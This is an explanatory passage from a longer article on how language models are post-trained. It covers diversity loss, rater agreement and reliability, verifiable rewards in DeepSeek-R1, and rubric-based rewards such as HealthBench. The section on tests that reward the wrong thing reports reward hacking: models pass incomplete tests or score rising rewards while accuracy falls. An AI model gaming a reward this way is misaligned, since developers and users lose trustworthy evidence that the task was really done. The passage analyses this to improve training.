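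The models also played hide-and-seek against a program that was given the probability of each hiding place and always searched the most likely one. A player who hides at random would escape about 86% of the time. The base model with 70 billion parameters escaped 75.5% of the time. The Tülu 3 version trained only on demonstrations escaped 53.1% of the time, and the version also trained on comparisons escaped 34.9% of the time. More than half of the drop therefore occurred before the training on comparisons.

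For poetry, they held four contests, each with 15 short poems on a topic such as coffee or sleep. People compared the poems in pairs for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but never the most pleasant. Its winning coffee poem opened with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while a post-trained model began "Rich aroma fills the air". Overall preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. This suggests that a model trained on preferences would learn to write pleasant poems at the expense of original ones, though four contests are not much evidence.

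### Causes other than raters

The hide-and-seek results suggest that demonstrations can reduce variety too. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked base models and their post-trained versions for stories that begin "Once upon a time". Larger base models varied their characters, places and genres more than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models generally varied them less. In the researchers' own training runs, using more examples reduced variety further, which they attribute to the narrow range of content in the examples. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that even the markers chat products put around a request can make outputs more alike.

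To preserve variety, Springer and colleagues label pretraining documents by topic and other features, so that the model learns to generate a label before the text. Post-training then teaches the model how to answer once it has a label, but doesn't change how it chooses labels. Models trained this way could lose as little as a sixth as much variety as models that undergo ordinary fine-tuning.

However, fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested four small models that had already learned to follow instructions. They compared how similar each model's answers to the same prompt were with how similar people's answers were. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a higher ratio means it is less varied. On social surveys, three of the models started with ratios between 1.6 and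 2.9. On programming problems, the models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some wrote more varied programs than people did.

Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from above and below. This agrees with Springer and colleagues' results if a model takes on the variety of its examples, whether narrow or wide. Skobelev and colleagues did not train on comparisons, and they accept that doing so can reduce variety. But they also cite research in which RLHF made summaries more alike and did not meaningfully affect the variety of answers to general instructions.

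### Getting variety back

Changing the prompt can recover part of the lost variety. Verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, asks the model for five responses with a probability for each. A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical joke, but the most typical response to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a varied list. In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. People also rated the results 25.7% higher, and more capable models benefited more.

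The probabilities may not cause the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asked for all the answers to a question. When GPT-4o could list up to 100 answers, coverage was 92.8% with the simple prompt and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories at once increased variety, but post-trained models still produced less varied stories than base models.

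A prompt also cannot stop a model from repeating itself across separate conversations, because each one starts afresh. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) covers 44,782 stories by 20 models, which kept reusing names such as Elara and Elias. When the most common names were banned, the models began overusing other names, many of which were not real. A much better method was to have the model leave the names blank and then propose several sets of names with probabilities. A separate program counted the names already used and favoured sets with rarer ones. The chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%.

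## How reliable raters are and how their work is checked

A reward model learns about quality only from raters' choices, which depend on the rater as well as on the outputs. Many requests, such as those for advice or stories, have no answer key, so developers often check raters against each other.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how much more often than chance different raters give the same judgement on the same output. Raw agreement, the simplest starting point, is the share of outputs on which two raters match. OpenAI's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% on 300 comparisons, above the 60% to 75% it gives as a reference range.

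Raw agreement can be low even when raters are fairly good. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and two raters each pick it 70% of the time, independently. Both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Under the same assumptions, raters would each have to be right about 84% of the time to agree 72.6% of the time.

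A measure called Cohen's kappa (κ) subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The two raters in the example have a κ of only 0.16.

Chance agreement is much higher when nearly every item should get the same answer. Two raters who each approve 99% of items at random will agree 98% of the time. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 97.75% of their judgements on one question, but the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so κ was −0.01. On another question they agreed 99.25% of the time, and κ was 0.985 because the answers were evenly split. High raw agreement on a one-sided question is weak evidence that raters would notice the rare exceptions.

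For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs:

ICC = Var(outputs) / (Var(outputs) + Var(raters) + Var(error))

Var(raters), the variance due to differences between raters, is high if some raters are stricter than others. Under a common guideline, an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which measures how consistent the ratings are, is poor below 0.40 and excellent at 0.75 or above.

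### What voting can and cannot fix

Developers can also have several people judge each output and take the majority's choice. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. That rises to 84% with five raters and approaches 100% as more are added.

Real raters share some errors, such as preferring familiar or flattering answers. Suppose that on 80% of comparisons each rater is right 80% of the time, but on the other 20% the worse answer is so persuasive that each rater is right only 30% of the time. Each rater is still right on 70% of comparisons on average.

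| | Errors independent | Some errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of three is right | 78% | 76% |
| Majority of a very large group is right | nearly 100% | 80% |
| Two raters agree | 58% | 66% |

On the fifth of comparisons where the wrong answer is persuasive, adding voters makes the majority more likely to choose it. Two raters also agree more often than before, although neither is more accurate, so high agreement is weak evidence that raters are right.

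### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to messages about mental health. The researchers wrote the messages to resemble those of people with conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, varying the severity of the symptoms and how openly the person described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the answers.

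The psychiatrists had 4 to 13 years of clinical experience. They practised and discussed the scales in a 90-minute session, then separately scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the ICC for a single psychiatrist's score and for the average of all three.

| Quality | One rater | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |
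| Practical steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Severity of possible harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| All scores together | 0.269 | 0.525 |

Only about 27% of the variation in the scores overall came from differences between answers. Averaging the scores of k raters raises the intraclass correlation (ICC) from its single-rater value to k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), so it would take nine such psychiatrists to reach an ICC of 0.75 overall, and 32 to reach it on boundaries.

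The three raters' scores differed most for the two kinds of answers that safety training depends on most: those that risked reinforcing hallucinations and those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts. Scores for both kinds were on average 0.60 points from the raters' mean, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD.

In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their scores. Rater A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores overall. Rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, and gave the lowest scores.

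The raters disagreed most about boundaries. Rater C gave a high score only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Rater A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Rater C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that Rater A gave a 4.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts hold different but defensible clinical philosophies, and that an average of their scores represents none of them. The evidence for this is strong on boundaries but weaker elsewhere. They take Rater C's very high harm scores to mean that this rater saw the most danger, but 5 on their scale means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C either saw the least danger or used the scale backwards. The ICC is also low partly because most of the answers scored fairly high, which left few bad answers to tell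 apart from good ones.

They also doubt that more training would help, since it might only pressure experts to conform. Training can raise measured agreement. In *ProcessPrefBench* (2026), two annotators judged how well answers followed a user's preferences, and the κ between them rose from 0.27 to 0.72 after calibration, in which raters discuss or practise the scale until they use it alike. For boundaries, a developer could specify in the instructions whether an explicit disclaimer is required. Rater C and Rater A could then agree on the score while still disagreeing about what an AI should do.

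### Raters who contradict themselves

The psychiatrists scored each answer only once, so some of their disagreement may come from individual psychiatrists scoring inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this kind of inconsistency in two public datasets of scores out of 100. In PRISM, one of the two, they found 683 cases where the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of those cases.

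One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting and offer of help, as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which identical exchanges received scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real preference to report, as with the greeting. In 14, the person had probably formed a view on the spot, and a different consideration came to mind each time. For example, the neutral answer about Kanye could seem balanced one day and evasive another. Four cases looked like careless mistakes, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. This sorting relies on the researchers' guesses about what people were thinking.

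In the second collection, PluriHarms, people scored how harmful requests were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording, and a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

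Raters who contradicted themselves less rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. But part of the link may be arithmetic, since someone who gives almost every request a score of 100 can hardly be inconsistent. The researchers did not test whether removing the least consistent raters would produce a better reward model.

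These results concern scores out of 100, whereas developers mostly train on comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one of two answers is clearly better. Inconsistency is a more serious problem for judgements about harm, politics or emotional support. A developer can measure it by showing each rater a few items twice. Choosing raters by background would not help, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

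### What a rating stands for

Whether disagreement among raters is an error depends on what the developer wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Suppose raters must decide whether a joke about religion is too offensive for a chatbot to tell. In the extension role, they apply the developer's standards to a case the developer has no time to judge. In the evidence role, they provide evidence about a fact, such as whether the joke would cause harm, or about what the public finds offensive. In the authority role, they decide on the public's behalf, much as a jury does.

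Each role calls for different raters and different checks:

| What the rating is | Whom to choose | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer's view | People who judge as the developer would | The developer's own answers, or agreement between raters | Majority vote |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between raters | Majority vote |
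| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know public opinion well | Neither of these tests | Percentages |
| Authority to decide | A random, representative sample | Neither of these tests | By a fair rule, such as majority vote |

OpenAI followed the first approach with InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in the evidence category. Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. It did not filter them by agreement and removed only a few, whose work was very poor.

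Mixing incompatible roles for raters causes problems. Removing everyone who disagrees with the company makes sense if raters extend its judgement, but it defeats the purpose of a sample meant to represent the public. A company that combined these roles could also appear to hand responsibility to the public while keeping control. Vague instructions cause similar problems. OpenAI told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose idea of harm they should use. Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each quality they judge. For the psychiatrists, that could mean treating their ratings of correctness as evidence and leaving the rule on disclaimers to whoever has the right to set it.

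### Error or legitimate difference

People also want different things from a chatbot. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common wish, at 49%, and most other values came up in less than a quarter of responses. Even those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. Respondents also disagreed about how human a model should seem and how strict its guardrails should be.

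A rater may also accept more than one answer to the same request. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. They let 20 Malaysians accept or reject each of three answers separately, with three people judging the answers to each of 107 requests. For 79% of the requests, at least two people accepted more than one of the answers, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most of them found acceptable.

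The percentage alone does not support Chua and colleagues' view that this is a sign of different cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of requests would still have had more than one answer with majority support. The reasons participants wrote are better evidence, since some drew on local customs or practical circumstances. A reward model can give two acceptable answers nearly equal scores, although RLHF may still amplify a small difference.

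### Screening, calibration and hidden tests

Most developers combine several checks. They screen applicants with sample tasks, give those they accept a written guide with examples, and have them practise on a shared set of outputs. They then hide test items among the real tasks. These include attention checks, whose answers are obvious to anyone reading carefully, and gold items, which are ordinary tasks that the developer or an expert has already answered.

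*DARC* (2026) describes a typical procedure for scores from 0 to 10. Raters practised first and received feedback. The researchers excluded anyone who repeatedly failed attention checks (for example, more than twice) or whose scores were too far from the expected score on more than about 20% of gold items. They then discarded the affected ratings and gave those items to someone else.

The number of gold items matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a good rater misses 10% of gold items, a poor one misses 30%, and the developer excludes anyone who misses more than 20%. With five gold items, this rule catches the poor rater 47% of the time and wrongly excludes the good one 8% of the time. With 20, the figures are 76% and 4%.

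Large projects also check whole batches. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference-collection project in which 9.4% of the training tasks were attention tests. The project removed anyone who failed two, and a group of tasks could not move to the main phase until raters had passed at least 85% of its tests. In all, the project removed more than 350 people. It also asked raters to explain in writing every choice in training and 28% of later choices.

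Gold items work only if there is a right answer, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preferences often have none. Developers can accept a range of scores instead. In *Play Favorites* (2025), three experts scored the same outputs, and any score between their lowest and highest counted as accurate. When judging whether an answer was complete, raters were accurate 87% of the time by this standard but agreed with each other only 67% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as κ does, was 0.47. A wide range allows for legitimate differences but can also count careless scores as accurate.

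Researchers could also exclude graders to get the result they want. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which compared two measures of quality, guarded against this. Three people graded each item, and a separate team could remove a grader only for reasons unrelated to either measure, such as failed attention checks. The team removed one person. Putting that person's 14 reviews back changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

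### Giving some raters more weight

Instead of excluding people, a developer can estimate each one's reliability, as REALM did for labels from a fixed list. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the equivalent for comparisons, which adds a reliability β to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

Here β measures how closely a rater's choices follow the scores, and is unrelated to the β that limits how far RLHF can change a model. If A scores 1 point higher than B, a rater with β = 2 chooses A 88% of the time, one with β = 0.5 chooses A 62% of the time, and one with β = 0 chooses at random.

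A single β per person is crude because someone may judge code well and medical advice badly, so newer versions let β vary with the type of request. A harder problem is that a careful person with minority views can look just like a careless one, because both make choices that fit the common scores poorly. Weighting therefore suits questions of fact better than questions of value. For questions of value, Liu, Shi and Sun say, the developer must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, a separate one for each group, or one for each person.

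Developers can also use these estimates to decide which questions to give to which raters. A comparison that 95% of raters would decide the same way provides about a fifth as much statistical information as one that would split them evenly, other things being equal. Close comparisons are therefore the most valuable for training, although raters agree on them least.

### Raters who secretly use AI

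All these checks assume that a person did the work. Cox (September 2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI to do the work. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*, the job was to assess users' prompts and the chatbot's responses.

Raters who secretly use AI undermine majority voting, even if the AI is as accurate as a person. If two of three raters copy the same model, its answer always wins. When the model and the raters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is then right 70% of the time, instead of the 78% expected from three independent raters. The copiers also agree with each other perfectly, which makes the data look more reliable, and a capable model will answer most gold items correctly.

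Estimates of how common this is come mainly from written tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers use AI to produce text. It also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people, said they had used AI for open-ended questions. Neither figure measures how many raters use AI to choose between two answers.

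Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed workers using AI. The rate was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed it. However, researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to take part. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in the survey.

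The most common reasons the 44 researchers became suspicious were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 64%. Only five used automatic detectors, which are unreliable, especially when someone has reworded the text. Most of the 44 had expected the problem, and about three-quarters of those had taken precautions such as warnings, attention checks or disabling copy and paste. 57% removed the suspected AI text, while 14% kept it without special treatment.

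Ratings are harder to check for AI use than written answers because a click has no writing style. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure how much a rater agrees with other people beyond what an AI's answers could produce. The developer has an AI answer the same questions, then groups the questions by the AI's answer. Within each group, a program measures how often the rater and another person give matching answers to the same question, then subtracts how often their answers match when taken from different questions.

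Suppose careful raters always agree with each other, and they choose A on 70% of the questions for which the AI chose A and B on the rest. Two careful raters match 100% of the time on the same question and 58% of the time on different ones, so each scores the difference, 0.42. Someone who copies the AI always answers A, which matches a careful rater 70% of the time whether or not the question is the same, so the copier scores zero. If the questions weren't grouped by the AI's answer, the copier would earn credit whenever the AI happened to agree with people.

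Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this method on two collections of subjective labels with simulated cheats, and it was the most robust of those they compared. It works best if the developer's AI resembles the one the cheat used. It can miss someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the AI's, and an honest rater whose views nobody shares may also score close to zero. Disabling copy and paste does little to prevent this kind of cheating, since a rater can read an AI's verdict on another screen and click the same answer. One researcher in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues preferred a small in-house team, with regular random checks of its work.

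## Automatic tests and expert-written checklists

For some tasks, a program can check the output instead of a human rater, and it gives the same result every time. Programs can't check most medical or legal advice this way, so developers use checklists, often written by experts, of what a good answer to each request should contain.

### Trial and error with a checker

Training with verifiable rewards starts with a problem whose answer a program can check. The model attempts it several times, the program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the better attempts more likely. The best-known case is DeepSeek's R1, which the company describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek used GRPO, which gives each attempt an advantage:

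A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect.

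If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, which Verma calls advantage collapse. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves, so developers need problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for it.

### What people still supply

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version in *Nature*, has a supplement that lists the reasoning tasks:

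| Task | Number | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Maths exam and competition problems | 26,000 | Final answer against a reference answer |
| Programming competition problems | 17,000 | Results on hidden tests |
| Bugs from real software projects | 8,000 | Whether the corrected code passes the unit tests |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 22,000 | Chosen option |
| Logic problems | 15,000 | Chosen option or number |

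Software generated some of the logic puzzles, but many of the other tasks came from exams, competitions and software projects, so people had already done much of the work of writing the problems and working out the answers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

People can also contribute indirectly, through their past work. The original tests for 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites were not public, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated new ones. It then checked the new tests against programmers' past submissions, first discarding tests that rejected submissions known to be correct, then selecting tests that caught submissions known to be wrong.

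### Reasoning without demonstrations

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning and its answer inside separate tags. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and using the tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, so programs scored about 5.3 million attempts without human grading.

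The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew much longer, and it used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often.

R1-Zero's post-training used no human demonstrations, but its base model was trained on plenty of human reasoning. The pretraining data contained a lot of maths and code, which DeepSeek says enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Some web pages in the data also contained answers from OpenAI's models. Researchers still dispute how far this kind of reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

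R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, which is unsurprising because its training did not reward readability. The model also followed only 46.6% of the prompts on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as length limits.

### What DeepSeek added to make R1

DeepSeek began again from the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

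1. **First examples.** The model imitated several thousand worked solutions. Human annotators had rewritten some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, and a language model had used their edits as a pattern for rewriting more. People then checked the results.
2. **Reasoning practice.** Reinforcement learning resumed with the automatic checks and a small new reward for keeping to one language.
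3. **More examples.** The model from the second stage generated several answers to each reasoning problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual answers, partly from the training data of its earlier V3 model. Annotators checked model-written reasoning that accompanied some of them.
4. **Preferences.** A second round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with two reward models. The one for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of answers, and the one for safety learned from 106,000 answers with "safe" or "unsafe" labels.

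The preferences about helpfulness came from DeepSeek-V3 rather than directly from people, although human editing shaped R1's style. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with their order randomised, and DeepSeek averaged the results.

The table shows the effect of each stage, in percentages. GPQA is the test of graduate-level science, and ArenaHard uses an AI judge to compare answers to general requests.

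| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

After training on the first examples, R1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower at competition maths. More reinforcement learning recovered most of that loss. The final R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA and on a Chinese maths olympiad test, where it got 78.8% compared with R1-Zero's 88.1%. Making a model pleasant to use can make it somewhat less accurate.

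The 17-point gain on ArenaHard in the last stage is weaker evidence of usefulness than it seems, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. The reward model had therefore learned from much the same kind of judgement that the test measures.

Other developers soon took up the approach. A researcher described R1 as "quite influential" in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Some developers later used the approach to train specialist models before combining them. Lambert's *Lecture 7* describes another variation in Composer 2.5, Cursor's programming model. An AI judge looks for common bugs in the model's attempts and inserts a hint where it finds one. The model then learns to write what it would have written with the hint, so the training identifies where an attempt went wrong as well as whether it failed.

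### Tests that reward the wrong thing

An automatic test checks only what its writer thought to include. Suppose a model must write a program that returns the larger of two numbers, and the tests use the pairs (3, 5) and (2, 9). A program that always returns the second number passes both tests. Training on these tests would reinforce that program as strongly as it would a correct one.

A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. A random guess on a four-option question earns the full reward a quarter of the time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes attempts to fix this in maths by adding checklist items that penalise faulty steps even when the final answer is correct.

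Adding rewards creates new ways for a model to score well without doing the task. Verma describes a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's remedy for models that exploit a reward with several parts is to make the reward depend on a correct answer. DeepSeek had similar trouble with its helpfulness reward model, whose scores rose while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

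### What to read in a computer-checked proof

A formal proof can cover every possible case, while a test tries a program on only some inputs. Someone states a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step of the proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. The result of this check can also serve as a verifiable reward, and nobody has to read a long proof to know that it is valid.

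A person must still read the formal statement and the definitions behind it to check that they match the intended claim. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A correct formal version is that for every number N there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime. If the writer leaves out "greater than N", then p = 3 works every time, because 3 and 5 are both prime. The checker would correctly accept that one-line proof, but the proof would not show that there are infinitely many pairs.

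Mistakes that make a statement false are easier to notice, because nobody can prove the statement. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is false if the writer forgets to exclude zero, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Mistakes are more dangerous when they make a statement easier to prove, especially in training, which rewards the model for any proof the checker accepts.

The same is true of proofs about software. A proof that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order does not rule out a program that always returns an empty list, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. With proof checking, people therefore don't have to review a long argument, but someone who understands the purpose must still review the much shorter statement being proved.

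### How a checklist becomes a reward

When no program can check whether an answer is good, a rubric can break that judgement into smaller questions. An expert lists what a correct answer must contain, adds likely mistakes, and words each item so that a grader without specialist knowledge can judge it separately. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Every answer must meet the rule "Exactly five distinct artifacts", while engaging language is a softer principle.

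Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model. Their simplest method has an AI judge mark each item as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), then calculates

reward = Σ w·c / Σ w

where w is the item's weight. They set the weights at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

In one of their examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for amounts of dissolved salts), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because rapid correction is risky. The table shows a shortened version of the rubric and two possible answers. Answer A calculates the full amount and recommends all of it, while Answer B recommends the smaller dose and explains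 why but shows no calculation.

| Item | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to give only part at first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **1.7 / 4.3 = 0.40** | **2.6 / 4.3 = 0.60** |

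The rubric ranks the answers correctly, but A still scores 0.40 for advice that could harm the patient. GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group, so if the other 15 attempts scored 0.2, training would make A more likely. A developer could prevent this by giving zero reward to any answer that recommends the wrong dose.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applied rubrics to medicine on a large scale. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, the benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, developed by 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the total for all the criteria it meets, divided by the most points it could earn. For example, an answer that earns 15 of 20 possible points but loses 6 for a dangerous suggestion scores 45%.

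GPT-4.1 does the grading. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was 0.709 on macro-F1, a measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally and has a maximum of 1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707. Physicians scored 0.672 when *MeditronFO* (2026) compared each one with the others, so GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

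This check covered only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. In the part of HealthBench that *Does the Citation Matter?* used, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. *MeditronFO* found that another AI grader was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on such criteria, so a model's score can depend on the grader. The physicians' grades cannot be used to tell which grader is right.

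Experts still disagree when they grade an answer item by item. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), 81.8% of the variation in physicians' grades remained unexplained after accounting for the physician and the criterion. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of this variation could come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians chose items and weights without a transparent rationale or a formal link to medical evidence.

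*HealthBench* reports that physicians who wrote answers without AI scored lower than the most advanced models. Its rubric, with about ten items per conversation, may favour long, thorough answers over the short ones a busy doctor would write. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that experts can recognise a better answer than they would write themselves.

### Rubrics in training

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The first version imitated expert answers, and an AI judge supplied the reward for all the others.

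| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge gives a score with no further help | 23.9 |
| Judge compares with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Judge uses a model-written rubric | 32.0 |
| Judge uses the physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Judge uses a model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

For the three rubric methods in this table, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. This generally worked better than adding up scores for the individual items.

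Rubrics written by a model were about as useful as the physicians' when the model had a reference answer to work from. This suggests that an expert could write a good answer instead of a checklist, although that saves no expert time if the answer takes as long to write. The rubrics' exact weights mattered little. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

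These gains may partly reflect the similarity between training and testing, because HealthBench also uses rubrics and the same AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers in both. The best evidence that the model learned something more general is a smaller gain on GPQA, a multiple-choice test that needs no rubric. Training with rubrics on science questions raised GPQA accuracy by up to 7% relative to training with an unaided judge.

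### The same lawyers, two methods

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics against human comparisons as methods of evaluation, which Gunjal and colleagues had not done. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, assessed answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments or revising a contract clause. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality, following instructions about depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance.

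Each lawyer switched methods after every task. On one task, they scored three answers with a rubric written by legal experts, and on the next, they compared three answers in pairs.

| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answer of higher intended quality came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
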